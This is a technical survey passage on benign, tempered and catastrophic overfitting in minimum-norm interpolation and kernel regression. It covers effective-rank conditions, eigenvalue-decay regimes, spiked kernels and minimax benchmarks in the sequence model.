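Such a floor arises when each of the p input features contains a little independent random variation. The spectrum is benign if p grows faster than n and the total variance of the floor, εp, is much smaller than n but not exponentially smaller.

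The lower limit allows a very small floor because the exponential part decays to it quickly. The boundary k* is about τ·ln(n/(εp)), so lowering the floor by a factor of ten adds only about 2.3τ components to the head. With τ = 1, n = 1,000, p = 100,000 and b = 1.5 as before, a floor of 10⁻⁵ gives k* = 7 and a variance of about 0.017σ², while a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ gives k* = 18 and a variance of about 0.028σ². With no floor, r_k is about 1.6 for every k, so no boundary exists and the variance is at least of order σ². The upper limit is needed to preserve the signal, because a tail with a total variance comparable to n would shrink the head coefficients substantially.

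### Dependent and heavy-tailed features

Kernel features, such as the cosine features in the previous section, are not independent. Tsigler and Bartlett proved the upper bound without assuming independence. They assumed instead that, with high probability, the largest eigenvalue of A_k is at most a constant times the smallest, which the earlier proof had derived from independence. The variance is then at most a constant times σ²(k/n + n/R_k), with k at or below k*. Their matching lower bound still requires independent components, so the variance for dependent features may be well below the upper bound.

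A high effective rank alone does not guarantee this condition. As a counterexample, Tsigler and Bartlett take inputs from any sub-Gaussian distribution and independently multiply each one by √2 or zero, with probability 1/2 each. This leaves the covariance, and therefore both effective ranks, unchanged. But with probability 1 − 2^(−n), at least one of the n inputs is zero. A linear model predicts zero for that input whatever its coefficients are, so it cannot fit the input's noisy label.

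The eigenvalues of A_k can be within a constant factor of each other only if the lengths of the tail parts of the n inputs are too. The squared lengths are the diagonal entries of A_k. The largest eigenvalue is at least the largest of these entries, and the smallest eigenvalue is at most the smallest. For sub-Gaussian data, Tsigler and Bartlett prove that it is enough if r_k is a sufficiently large multiple of n and the tail part of an input is almost never much shorter than usual.

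They also treat features with much heavier tails, where the probability of a value beyond t falls only like t^(−h) with h > 4. The condition then holds if the tail parts of all inputs have similar lengths and a modified effective rank is large compared with n. This rank is the squared ratio of the tail part's typical length to its largest scale along any single direction. Harmless interpolation therefore doesn't depend on Gaussian-like features, although it does depend on the lengths being similar.

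### Targets that are not linear

The theorem assumes that the average label is a linear function of the features. Otherwise, the part of the label that a linear model cannot represent looks like noise but depends on the input. Shamir (2023) studied this case in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, with k head features of any distribution and a tail so high-dimensional that the tail parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular.

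In that setting A_k is nearly diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the tail parts. The smallest squared norm of tail coefficients that fill the gaps, gᵀA_k⁻¹g, becomes Σ_j g_j²/‖x_j,tail‖², summed over the samples j. As n grows, this sum dominates ‖v‖², and the head coefficients converge to a weighted least-squares solution. Inputs with short tail parts get more weight because filling their gaps takes larger tail coefficients.

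The weights do no systematic harm when the target is linear, because any weighting then leads to the same coefficients, but they can when the target is not linear. Suppose the head is a single feature that always equals 1, and inputs come in two equally common kinds. The first kind has label 0 and a squared tail length of 1, and the second has label 1 and a squared tail length of 3. The tail parts point in random directions, so they carry no linear information about the label. The best linear predictor is then the constant 0.5. The interpolator gives the second kind one third of the weight of the first, so its constant converges to (1/3)/(4/3) = 0.25. This adds 0.0625 to the test error, and more data will not remove it.

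The tail lengths in this example differ by a bounded factor, so the example meets Tsigler and Bartlett's condition and lacks only a linear target. If the tail lengths were all equal, the weights would be too, and the problem would disappear. Independent features come close to this, because their tail lengths concentrate around a single value.

Shamir derives a more general limitation from the fact that an interpolator minimizes many training losses at once. Squared error and absolute error are both zero only at an exact fit, so gradient methods that start from zero and reach an exact fit end at the same minimum-norm interpolator for both. But the best prediction is the mean of the label under squared error and the median under absolute error. If the noise is skewed, these differ, so one fit can't be optimal for both, and benign overfitting under one loss can rule it out under another.

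Overfitting is more often harmless in classification, because only the sign of the prediction matters. With the usual classification losses, gradient descent converges in direction to the max-margin predictor, the smallest coefficient vector that puts every training example on its correct side by a margin of at least 1. Shamir proves that this predictor's head coefficients converge to those that minimize a weighted squared hinge loss, which penalizes examples that fall short of the margin. Minimizing this loss is often a good substitute for minimizing classification errors. When a linear rule separates the classes except for some randomly flipped labels, overfitting is benign for almost any distribution of the head features, at least up to some positive flip rate. Under stronger assumptions, such as a mixture of symmetric distributions, it is benign at any flip rate below 50%.

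### Other norms

Optimizers other than gradient descent can lead to interpolators that minimize a different norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* covers the norms (Σ_i|θ_i|^a)^(1/a) for every a > 1, with independent sub-Gaussian features that need not be Gaussian. The limit a = ∞ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. Suppose the head has k components and contains the whole signal, and the tail has m components with equal eigenvalue λ. Let a′ be the dual exponent, defined by 1/a + 1/a′ = 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n and

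λ·m^(2/a′)·k^(max(2/a − 1, 0)) ≪ n ≪ m^(min(2/a′, 1)).

For the Euclidean norm, a = a′ = 2, and the condition becomes λm ≪ n ≪ m, which matches the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues.

As a approaches 1, the required number of tail components grows rapidly. For a = 1.1, m must be much larger than n^5.5, which is 10¹¹ for 100 samples.

When the interpolator minimizes its largest coefficient, the left-hand condition tightens to λm² ≪ n. The harmless tail of 10,000 components with eigenvalue 0.001 fails this condition, since λm² is 100,000 and n is 100. With so many tail components, tiny coefficients are enough to fit every label. If the features are Gaussian, the noise has variance 1 and the ten head coefficients all equal 1, the approximation behind the theorem gives fitted head coefficients of about 0.12, compared with about 0.90 for the Euclidean interpolator. The same eigenvalues can therefore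 be harmless for gradient descent and harmful for an optimizer that favours a small maximum coefficient.

For the norm with a = 1 (the sum of the absolute coefficients) and Gaussian features of equal variance, the excess risk due to noise falls like σ²/ln(p/n), so it vanishes if p grows fast enough. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* shows that this result depends on the Gaussian distribution. Its counterexample uses features that equal +√λ or −√λ with equal probability. With more than 2n·2^n such features and a suitable noise distribution, there is a probability of at least 1/5 that the excess risk is at least σ²·ln(n)/9, which grows with the sample size.

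The difference comes from the norm the tail coefficients need to fill the gaps g. With Gaussian tail features, this norm is close to a multiple of the Euclidean length of g, so the head coefficients come close to ordinary least squares. With exponentially many two-valued features, every pattern of signs across the n samples appears as some feature. The norm is then proportional to the largest single gap, so the head coefficients minimize the largest error and depend heavily on a few extreme noise values.

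### Explaining the result through the norm

Bartlett and colleagues' proof starts from the closed formula for one interpolator. Uniform convergence instead bounds the error of every model in a class at once. The capacity theorem of statistical learning theory does this, but it gives no guarantee for a class that can fit any labels. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, restrict the class to models that fit every training label and have a norm of at most B.

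For Gaussian data and any B ≥ ‖θ‖, they prove that with high probability all of these models satisfy

test error ≤ (1 + γ)·B²·T_k/n,

where γ tends to zero if k/n and 1/r_k do. They also bound the norm of the minimum-norm interpolator. If the tail's effective ranks are large enough, it is at most about ‖θ‖ + σ√(n/T_k). Using this as B gives

test error ≤ about (σ + ‖θ‖√(T_k/n))².

Memorizing the noise adds σ√(n/T_k) to the norm. The bound multiplies the squared norm by T_k/n, so the noise contributes σ² to the bound on test error, which is the error no predictor can avoid. In the harmless tail, with T_k = 10 and n = 100, the noise adds about 10σ² to the squared norm, and multiplying by T_k/n = 0.1 gives σ². The other term, ‖θ‖√(T_k/n), vanishes if the tail variance T_k is small compared with n. The excess risk vanishes if k/n, ‖θ‖√(T_k/n) and n/R_k all tend to zero. These sufficient conditions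 are slightly more general than those of Bartlett and colleagues.

This argument also applies when training finds an interpolator whose norm is only close to the minimum. If the norm is 10% above the minimum, the test error should be at most about 1.21σ² in the limit. The bound multiplies the squared norm by the variance of the features, so the norms of two fits are comparable only if their features have the same eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues observed a larger norm and lower error on MNIST after wavelet preprocessing, which does not contradict the bound because the preprocessing changes the kernel's eigenvalues.

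Bartlett and Long cast doubt on this kind of explanation in 2020, when they proved that no bound on the excess risk can be tight if it depends only on the fitted predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues avoid this obstacle by bounding the gap between training and test error instead of the excess risk, and by using the fact that the training error is zero.

Their guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. The proof requires γ ≤ 1, and the constant in front of √(k/n) in γ can be as large as 66. With that constant, n has to be more than 4,000 times k before the bound applies. The proof also depends on Gaussian data. Koehler and colleagues expect a version of the Euclidean bound to hold more widely, but they did not prove it. They also extended the method to the sum of absolute coefficients, where the two-valued features show that the conclusion does not hold for all sub-Gaussian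 data.

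## Eigenvalue decay and the three kinds of overfitting in kernel models

If the eigenvalues stay fixed as n grows, interpolation is harmless only when they decay just slightly faster than 1/i. For faster decay, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives only a lower bound of order σ² on the excess risk, so the risk could level off or keep rising as n grows. Mallinar and colleagues worked out which happens for kernel regression.

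The three kinds of overfitting apply to any learning procedure, meaning a rule that returns a model for each sample size n. The rule may change with n, for example by narrowing a kernel as n grows. Let R_n be the expected test error with n samples and R* the lowest test error that any predictor can reach, which is σ² in regression.

| | Regression | Classification, K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
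| Benign | R_n tends to R* | R_n tends to R* |
| Tempered | R_n tends to a finite value above R* | R_n tends to a value between R* and 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | R_n tends to infinity | R_n tends to 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing |

Copying the label of the nearest training point is tempered. As n grows, the nearest point gets arbitrarily close, so the prediction approaches the correct value plus that point's noise, and the excess risk tends to σ². Averaging the nearest ln n labels is benign, but it does not fit every training label. Always predicting zero also counts as tempered if the target is not zero, so a tempered method need not be useful.

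### The theorem for kernels

Mallinar and colleagues took the limit of the risk formula as n grows. They assumed that the kernel has infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues with a finite sum, and that the target has no weight on components with eigenvalue zero. The results are:

- Fitting is benign with any fixed ridge δ > 0. Without a ridge, it is benign if λ_i = 1/(i ln^a i) with a > 1.
- Without a ridge, λ_i = i^(−α) with α > 1 is tempered, and the test error tends to ασ².
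- Without a ridge, λ_i = i^(−ln i) or any faster decay is catastrophic.

The target coefficients do not appear in these limits. As n grows, κ falls to zero, so the learnability of every component with a nonzero eigenvalue tends to 1 and the missed signal vanishes. The test error is then σ² times the factor

C = n/(n − ΣL_i²),

which Zhou and colleagues call the overfitting coefficient. Without a ridge the learnabilities sum to n, so C also equals n/ΣL_i(1 − L_i).

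### Why a power law gives ασ²

For λ_i = i^(−α), the learnability is L_i = 1/(1 + κi^α). It falls steadily with i, so replacing the sum over i by an integral changes it by at most 1, which is negligible next to n. Substituting x = κ^(1/α)·i gives

n = ΣL_i ≈ κ^(−1/α) I₁, with I₁ = ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + x^α),

ΣL_i² ≈ κ^(−1/α) I₂, with I₂ = ∫₀^∞ dx/(1 + x^α)².

Dividing the second line by the first leaves ΣL_i²/n ≈ I₂/I₁. Integrating I₁ by parts, with a boundary term that vanishes because α > 1, gives

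I₁ = α ∫₀^∞ x^α/(1 + x^α)² dx = α(I₁ − I₂).

Substituting (1 + x^α) − 1 for x^α in the last step gives I₂ = (1 − 1/α)I₁, so ΣL_i²/n tends to 1 − 1/α and C tends to α. The excess risk is (α − 1)σ². Mallinar and colleagues evaluated both integrals in closed form, and so much cancelled that they suspected a simpler derivation existed.

More data do not reduce the share of the fitted noise that lands in components that affect the predictions, because the learnability of component i depends only on i/n. For α = 2, it falls from 0.9 at i = 0.21n to 0.1 at i = 1.91n. The partly fitted components are therefore numbers 212 to 1,910 with a thousand samples, and 212,000 to 1,910,000 with a million.

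If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, λ_i = e^(−i), the learnability drops from 0.9 to 0.1 over about four components, however large n is. The sum ΣL_i(1 − L_i) stays close to 1, so C is about n. Nearly every component is either fully fitted or ignored, so the model behaves like a regression with as many parameters as samples, whose test error diverges.

A ridge δ changes the limit because it keeps κ at or above δ/n, whereas without a ridge κ shrinks like n^(−α). With α = 2, δ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, only about the first 300 components have a learnability above one half, and the noise adds about 0.025σ² to the test error, compared with σ² without a ridge. The limit still changes if the ridge shrinks as n grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than n^(1−α).

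### Laplace, ReLU and Gaussian kernels

The Laplace kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖/w) and the Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/w²), where the bandwidth w sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. According to Mallinar and colleagues, if the inputs fill a d-dimensional surface, the ith eigenvalue of the Laplace kernel falls like i^(−(d+1)/d). Here d may be far smaller than the number of input coordinates. The tangent kernels of ReLU networks, whose units output max(0, x), have the same decay on a sphere.

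With α = (d + 1)/d, the theorem predicts an excess risk of σ²/d for both, which is σ² in one dimension and 0.1σ² in ten. The bandwidth does not affect the limit as long as it stays fixed, because only the eigenvalue decay matters for large n.

In one dimension, the theorem predicts the right kind of overfitting, but the size it predicts is too high, as it was for the weighted cosine features. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) describes the Laplace interpolator on a line as a rope hanging from nails at the training points. When the training points are close together, the interpolator is nearly straight between neighbours, so the excess risk is again about 2σ²/3.

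The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel fall roughly like e^(−i^(2/d)), faster than any power law, so interpolation with a fixed bandwidth is catastrophic. In high dimensions, this shows up only at very large sample sizes. If the eigenvalues were exactly e^(−i^(2/d)), the formula would give a noise-only test error of 10σ² at about 10 samples for d = 2 and at about 300 million samples for d = 10.

Mallinar and colleagues tested the predictions on synthetic data. They first used 10,000 independent Gaussian features with eigenvalues exactly i^(−α). As n grew, the test error approached ασ², and at n = 1,024 it was already close to that value across the range of α. They then fitted kernels to inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, with labels that were pure noise of variance 1, and measured how far the predictions were from zero:

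- The Gaussian kernel with δ = 0.1 had an error that fell toward zero.
- The Laplace kernel without a ridge had an error that levelled off.
- The Gaussian kernel without a ridge had an error that eventually rose with n. In higher dimensions the rise began later, and on a 1,000-dimensional sphere it had not begun at a million samples.

In a separate experiment with the Laplace kernel, the excess risk fell roughly as 1/d. The data were insufficient to determine whether it approaches σ²/d or a smaller multiple of 1/d.

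### A criterion based on effective rank

The theorem covers specific families of eigenvalues. Mallinar and colleagues conjectured that power laws mark the border in general, so that overfitting is benign when eigenvalues decay more slowly than a power law and catastrophic when they decay faster. Zhou and colleagues found a criterion that applies to any fixed set of infinitely many nonzero eigenvalues for which the ratio k/r_k has a limit. Without a ridge, overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive finite number, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity.

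Since r_k is the total variance of the tail divided by its largest eigenvalue,

k/r_k = kλ_{k+1} / Σ_{i>k} λ_i.

The ratio is the total variance of the tail divided by k times the variance of the tail's largest component. If the ratio is far above 1, noise can spread over many more than k components.

| Eigenvalues | Limit of k/r_k | Overfitting coefficient C | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i ln^a i), a > 1 | 0 | tends to 1 | no well-known kernel |
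| i^(−α), α > 1 | α − 1 | tends to α | Laplace, ReLU tangent kernel on a sphere |
| e^(−i) | infinity | grows like n | Gaussian kernel in two dimensions, roughly |

One place in the first row is empty because Mallinar and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both report knowing of no common kernel whose eigenvalues decay this slowly in a fixed dimension. So when an ordinary kernel interpolates noisy labels, its overfitting is at best tempered as more data of the same kind arrive.

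Zhou and colleagues also changed what they compare the interpolating model with. Mallinar and colleagues compare it with the best possible predictor, so a poor result can come from fitting the noise or from a kernel that does not suit the target. To isolate the effect of fitting the noise, Zhou and colleagues define the cost of overfitting as

(test error without a ridge) / (test error with the best-tuned ridge),

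both at the same sample size. They prove that, under the risk formula, this ratio is never larger than C, for any target. The proof is short:

1. The test error of a ridge model is its own overfitting coefficient, which is at least 1, times the sum of the missed signal and σ².
2. A ridge raises κ, so it can only increase the missed signal. The test error with any ridge is therefore at least the missed signal without one, plus σ².
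3. The test error without a ridge is C times that same sum.

The bound is exact when the target is zero, and the cost also tends to C whenever the tuned ridge model's test error approaches σ². For harder targets the cost can be smaller, because both models miss much of the signal.

Zhou and colleagues also bound C at a finite sample size:

C ≤ 1/[(1 − k/n)(1 − n/(k + r_k))] for any k < n with k + r_k > n.

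With 100 samples, a head of 10 components, and the harmless tail of 10,000 components with eigenvalue 0.001, the bound is 1.12 and the exact value is 1.10. If the signal lies entirely in that tail, the interpolating model loses almost all of it and may have a very high test error. Its error is still at most 12% above that of the best ridge model, because the ridge model loses the signal too.

### What has been proved in fixed dimension

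The theorem and the criterion both rely on the risk formula, which treats the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. For the Laplace kernel, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) gave an earlier proof without that assumption in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*. They showed that for a smooth nonzero target in a fixed, odd dimension d, with noise equal to +1 or −1, the excess risk stays above a positive constant with high probability. The constant depends on d but not on n, and the bound holds for every bandwidth, even one chosen after seeing the data.

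Their argument splits the bandwidths at the typical distance between neighbouring points, about n^(−1/d):

- With a wider kernel, a small norm forces the fit to be smooth. The fit differs from the target by 1 at every training point, so it must also differ from it in a small region around the point. Each region has a volume of about 1/n and there are about n of them, so together they contribute a constant error.
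- With a much narrower kernel, the fit falls back toward zero between the training points and loses a fixed share of the signal.

*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for a class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, again for any bandwidth. It treats the training inputs as fixed positions instead of random draws.

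These proofs rule out benign overfitting but don't show whether the overfitting is tempered or catastrophic. *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* (Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro, 2024) uses the risk formula to classify overfitting by how fast the bandwidth shrinks, for the Gaussian kernel on a sphere with a d-dimensional surface. If the bandwidth shrinks faster than n^(−1/d), the test error stays finite but is eventually no better than that of always predicting zero. If it shrinks more slowly, the test error tends to infinity. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, overfitting is tempered, but the model is still worse than predicting zero when the noise is large enough. The paper leaves open whether the model can do better than predicting zero when the noise is small.

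These results also apply to models that don't fit every label. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) studies kernels whose norm measures derivatives up to a certain order, such as the Laplace kernel. It proves that in fixed dimension, with high probability, a fit has an excess risk of at least a constant times σ² if its training error is at least a fixed fraction below σ² and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolator's.

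They also proved that ReLU tangent kernels on a sphere have an expected excess risk of at least a constant times σ². This holds in every dimension, with no ridge or with any ridge up to order n^(1−α), where α is the decay exponent of the eigenvalues. The risk formula gives the same threshold, so the Gaussian assumption leads to the right scale for the ridge on the sphere.

The assumption is less reliable for other inputs. Cheng and colleagues proved the tempered and catastrophic cases for independent sub-Gaussian features, where excess risk grows at least in proportion to n if the eigenvalues decay exponentially. The ReLU tangent kernel on a disk has dependent features, and its test error grew with n even though its eigenvalues follow a power law. *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) attributes this growth to the variance term, which stayed bounded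 for the Laplace kernel on the same disk.

With a strong ridge, the same study's upper bound on test error is identical for dependent and independent features. The two cases differ only when the ridge is weak or absent. Power-law eigenvalue decay therefore doesn't guarantee tempered overfitting when the features are dependent, and Cheng and colleagues left open which other property of the kernel determines the outcome.

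### Kernels with narrow spikes

Benign overfitting is possible in a fixed dimension if the kernel changes with n in a particular way. Haas and colleagues add a small, very narrow spike to an ordinary kernel K:

K_new(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + ρ·exp(−‖x − x′‖/w),

where ρ is the height of the spike and w is its width. If w is much smaller than the distance between any two training points, the spike adds ρ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. A ridge of δ = ρ changes the matrix in the same way. At a new input, the spike is nearly zero unless a training point is extremely close. The predictions there are almost the same as those of ridge regression with the ordinary kernel, although the model fits every training label exactly.

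The spike must be narrower than the distance between the closest pair of points, not just the typical distance between neighbours. Among n points there are about n²/2 pairs, so the closest pair is about n^(−2/d) apart. Haas and colleagues prove that the excess risk tends to zero if w shrinks slightly faster than this and ρ tends to zero slowly enough. For sufficiently smooth targets and a suitable ρ, the excess risk falls at the best rate any method can achieve, up to a factor of ln²n.

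This works because the spike's total variance ρ is spread over about w^(−d) components, more than n² at the required width. Interpolation is harmless when the tail has far more components than samples and nearly equal eigenvalues, and the spike adds such a tail. For any fixed w, the eigenvalues eventually return to a power law, but only after a flat stretch of more than n eigenvalues. Adding the spike does not change the set of functions with finite norm, so this set alone does not determine whether overfitting is harmful.

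Haas and colleagues fitted 15 noisy points on a circle with an ordinary Laplace kernel and a spiked version of it. The ordinary kernel's fit bent toward the noise over wide stretches, while the spiked kernel's fit followed the true function closely except for sharp spikes at the training points. They obtained a fit similar to the spiked kernel's from a very wide two-layer network after adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to its ReLU units. *Benign Overfitting with Quantum Kernels* (2025) uses the same construction for kernels computed on quantum hardware.

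### Dimension that grows with the sample

A long, flat stretch of eigenvalues also arises with an unmodified kernel if the number of input coordinates, d, grows with n. For inputs uniform on a sphere in d dimensions and a kernel that depends only on the dot product of two inputs, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, and all those of the same degree share one eigenvalue. There are d of degree 1, about d²/2 of degree 2 and about d³/6 of degree 3, so the blocks of equal eigenvalues grow rapidly with degree.

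With d = 1,000, there are about 500,000 components up to degree 2 and about 167 million of degree 3. A sample of 10 million is 20 times the first number and about one-seventeenth of the second. In this case, a bound from Medvedev and colleagues limits the test error from noise alone to 1.12σ².

In general, if n grows like d^l and l is not an integer, the sample size falls between two blocks and C tends to 1. Zhou and colleagues derive this from the effective ranks, since the head has about d^⌊l⌋ components, far fewer than n, and the tail has an effective rank of at least about d^⌈l⌉, far more than n. However, the model recovers only the part of the target made of polynomials up to degree ⌊l⌋, and the variance of the rest stays in the test error. With n between d² and d³, for example, it can learn at most a quadratic function.

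*Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* (2022) proves that the Gaussian replacement, which earlier work had assumed, is valid for kernel regression in high dimension.

Medvedev and colleagues show, under the risk formula, that overfitting with a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth is benign if the dimension is d = 2^√(log₂ n), which grows more slowly than any power of n. At that rate, 16 coordinates correspond to 65,536 samples, and 256 coordinates to 2⁶⁴. The degree of the polynomials that the model can learn may then rise with d. Growth at the rate d = log₂ n is too slow for benign overfitting with a broad class of dot-product kernels, because the blocks just below and just above the sample size both remain comparable to n.

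The same problem occurs when l is an integer. The number of components in one block is then proportional to n, which is too many for the sample to estimate fully and too few to spread the noise thinly, so overfitting is tempered. As n increases with d fixed, the test error can rise each time n approaches the size of another block and fall once n passes it, which produces a curve with several descents.

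## Intermediate components: where signal and noise cannot be separated

A block of about as many eigenvalues as samples does harm because its components are intermediate, meaning that the fit neither fully recovers nor ignores them. A component can be intermediate for two reasons. Its eigenvalue may be close to the implicit ridge κ, so that the minimum-norm interpolator fits only part of its coefficient. This depends on the spectrum and on n. Or its signal may be too weak to detect from n noisy labels. This depends on the target and the noise, and no choice of method removes it. Below, "partly fitted" describes the first kind of component and "borderline" the second.

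### Eigenvalues near the implicit ridge

A component with learnability 1/2 loses a quarter of its signal variance, since (1 − L_i)² = 1/4. Label noise adds a quarter as much to the test error through it as through a fully fitted component. Without a ridge the learnabilities add up to n, so the ratio

ℓ = ΣL_i²/n = Σ(L_i · L_i)/ΣL_i

is an average learnability in which each component counts in proportion to its own L_i. The variance term is σ²ℓ/(1 − ℓ).

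For 100 samples, the table shows how much of the total of 100 comes from components with large, medium and small L_i.

| Eigenvalues | L_i above 0.9 | L_i from 0.1 to 0.9 | L_i below 0.1 | ℓ | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1 and 10,000 of 0.001 | 9 | 0 | 91 | 0.09 | 0.10σ² |
| i^−1.1 | 1 | 19 | 80 | 0.09 | 0.09σ² |
| 10 of 1 and 200 of 0.05 | 9 | 91 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0σ² |
| i^−2 | 20 | 59 | 21 | 0.50 | 1.0σ² |
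| e^−i | 98 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 99σ² |

The first and third rows are two of the tails compared earlier. The first row has no partly fitted components, while every tail component in the third row is partly fitted.

For λ_i = i^−2, the band of partly fitted components runs from 0.21n to 1.91n, as noted above. Put x = √κ·i, so that L_i = 1/(1 + x²) and the band runs from x = 1/3 to x = 3. Its share of ΣL_i² follows from

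∫ dx/(1 + x²)² = ½[x/(1 + x²) + arctan x].

The first term in the bracket equals 0.3 at both ends of the band, so it cancels, leaving ½(arctan 3 − arctan ⅓) = 0.464. The total for all components is π/4 = 0.785, so the partly fitted components account for 59% of ΣL_i². The first 0.21n components account for 40%, and those beyond 1.91n account for 1%.

These shares are the same at every sample size, because the band and the fully fitted group below it both grow in proportion to n. As n increases, some partly fitted components become fully fitted, but new ones take their place, so the overfitting stays tempered.

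A narrow intermediate band does not prevent fitted noise from raising test error. For λ_i = i^−α, the band spans a factor of 81^(1/α) in i, which is 54 for α = 1.1, 9 for α = 2 and 3 for α = 4. But for α = 4, the fully fitted components supply two thirds of ΣL_i², and the variance term is 3σ². With exponential decay, the band stays about four components wide, yet overfitting is catastrophic. A gap in the learnabilities helps only if a long tail of components follows it to absorb the noise.

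The fit sets L_i from λ_i and κ alone, whether or not the component carries any signal. One can ask what value would have been best. Let the signal along component i have variance v_i = λ_iθ_i², and let q be the test error divided by n. The component then adds (1 − L_i)²v_i + L_i²q to the test error, which is smallest at

L_i = v_i/(v_i + q).

Half-fitting a component is therefore the right choice when v_i equals q, which is about σ²/n for a good predictor. Partly fitted components are a problem because their signal is often far below this level.

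### The sequence model

To see what n samples can reveal about each component, rescale every component to variance 1, writing φ_i for the feature x_i/√λ_i. From here to the end of the section, θ_i is the coefficient of φ_i, which is √λ_i times the earlier θ_i, so that θ_i² is the variance of the signal along component i. Average the labels against the feature:

z_i = (1/n) Σ_j y_j φ_i(x_j).

The features are uncorrelated, so for large n the average picks out θ_i, plus an average of n noise terms with variance σ²/n:

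z_i = θ_i + σξ_i/√n,

where the ξ_i are uncorrelated with variance 1. Statisticians call this the sequence model. The excess risk of an estimate is Σ_i(θ̂_i − θ_i)², and the eigenvalues have dropped out of the problem, except that they may suggest which components to trust.

The approximation ignores the fact that, in a finite sample, the signal along one component leaks into the averages for the others and acts as extra noise. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the approximation only as motivation and treats kernel regression separately. The model also does not describe interpolation. Setting θ̂_i = z_i in every component would add σ²/n to the error for each one, so the total would be infinite for an infinite spectrum. The minimum-norm interpolator instead shrinks most components heavily.

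Suppose that someone knew the true coefficients but could only keep each z_i or replace it by zero. Keeping it costs σ²/n on average, and dropping it costs θ_i². The best choice for every component gives the benchmark

Σ_i min(θ_i², σ²/n).

Johnstone (1998), in *Oracle Inequalities and Nonparametric Function Estimation*, calls this benchmark the ideal risk. A rule that needs the unknown coefficients is called an oracle. Allowing partial shrinkage would lower the benchmark by at most half, because the best shrinkage of component i has risk θ_i²q/(θ_i² + q), where q = σ²/n, and this is at least half the smaller of θ_i² and q.

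If the squared coefficients fall as θ_i² = i^−(2r+1), the signal sinks below the noise at component

i* = (n/σ²)^(1/(2r+1)).

The components up to i* cost i*σ²/n. The signal beyond i* adds up to about i*^(−2r)/(2r), which equals i*σ²/(2rn). The benchmark is therefore

(1 + 1/(2r)) · (σ²/n)^(2r/(2r+1)),

which falls as n^(−2r/(2r+1)), more slowly than 1/n. Take r = 1, σ = 1 and n = 1,000. The noise variance per component is 0.001, and i^−3 reaches it at i* = 10. Estimating ten coefficients costs 0.010, and the signal that remains beyond them has a variance of 0.0045, so the benchmark is 0.0145.

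Components 5 to 21 are borderline, with a signal variance within a factor of ten of the noise, and they account for 65% of the benchmark. With more data, later components take their place. The number of borderline components grows like n^(1/3), and their share of the benchmark stays above 60%.

If k of the target's coefficients are much larger than σ/√n and the rest are zero, the benchmark is σ²k/n. If the coefficients instead decay too slowly to have a natural cutoff, such as θ_i² = 1/i over a million components, the benchmark falls only logarithmically in n until n approaches the number of components. Huang and colleagues include this kind of target among their examples.

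| Target | Total signal variance | Benchmark, n = 1,000 | Benchmark, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 coefficients of size 1 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| θ_i² = i^−3 | 1.2 | 0.0145 | 0.00015 |
| θ_i² = 1/i, i up to a million | 14.4 | 7.9 | 1.0 |

With a thousand times more data, the error falls by a factor of 1,000 in the first case, 97 in the second and 8 in the third.

### Where interpolation puts the noise

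The partly fitted components and the borderline ones can lie far apart in the same problem. Suppose the eigenvalues are i^−2, the signal variances are i^−3, and again σ = 1 and n = 1,000. The borderline components are then numbers 5 to 21, while the minimum-norm interpolator partly fits numbers 212 to 1,910. In that second range the signal variance is at most about 10⁻⁷, ten thousand times smaller than the noise variance σ²/n = 10⁻³, so practically everything the interpolator fits there is noise.

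The risk formula gives the interpolator an excess risk of about 1.0, roughly seventy times the benchmark. Nearly all of this excess comes from noise, since the signal the interpolator misses has a variance of only about 10⁻⁶. Interpolation forces κ down until the learnabilities add up to n, even though only about ten components are worth estimating. With a ridge or shorter training, the partly fitted components can instead lie near the borderline between components that are worth estimating and those that are not.

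### Why no method can do better

The benchmark assumes one particular way of estimating, namely to keep or to drop each z_i. To show that nothing cleverer would help much, consider a single component whose coefficient is either 0 or σ/√n, and ask how well the labels can settle which. The lecture notes *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* contain a general answer: with n samples, any rule for choosing between two hypotheses has, under at least one of them, an error probability of at least

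¼ · e^(−n·KL).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two distributions of a single labelled sample are. With Gaussian noise it equals θ_i²/(2σ²). For θ_i = σ/√n this is 1/(2n), so n·KL = 1/2 for every n, and the bound is 0.15. In the sequence model with Gaussian noise, the error rate can be computed exactly. The best rule picks whichever of the two values is closer to z_i, and it is wrong 31% of the time. For a coefficient ten times as large, the same rule is wrong about three times in ten million.

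Any estimate of θ_i gives a test, which chooses whichever of the two values is nearer to the estimate. If every test is wrong at least 31% of the time in one of the two cases, then every estimate is off by at least half the gap, σ/(2√n), at least that often in one of them. Its average squared error in that case is at least 0.31/4, or about 0.08, times σ²/n. So no method can guarantee an error in this component far below the σ²/n that comes from keeping z_i.

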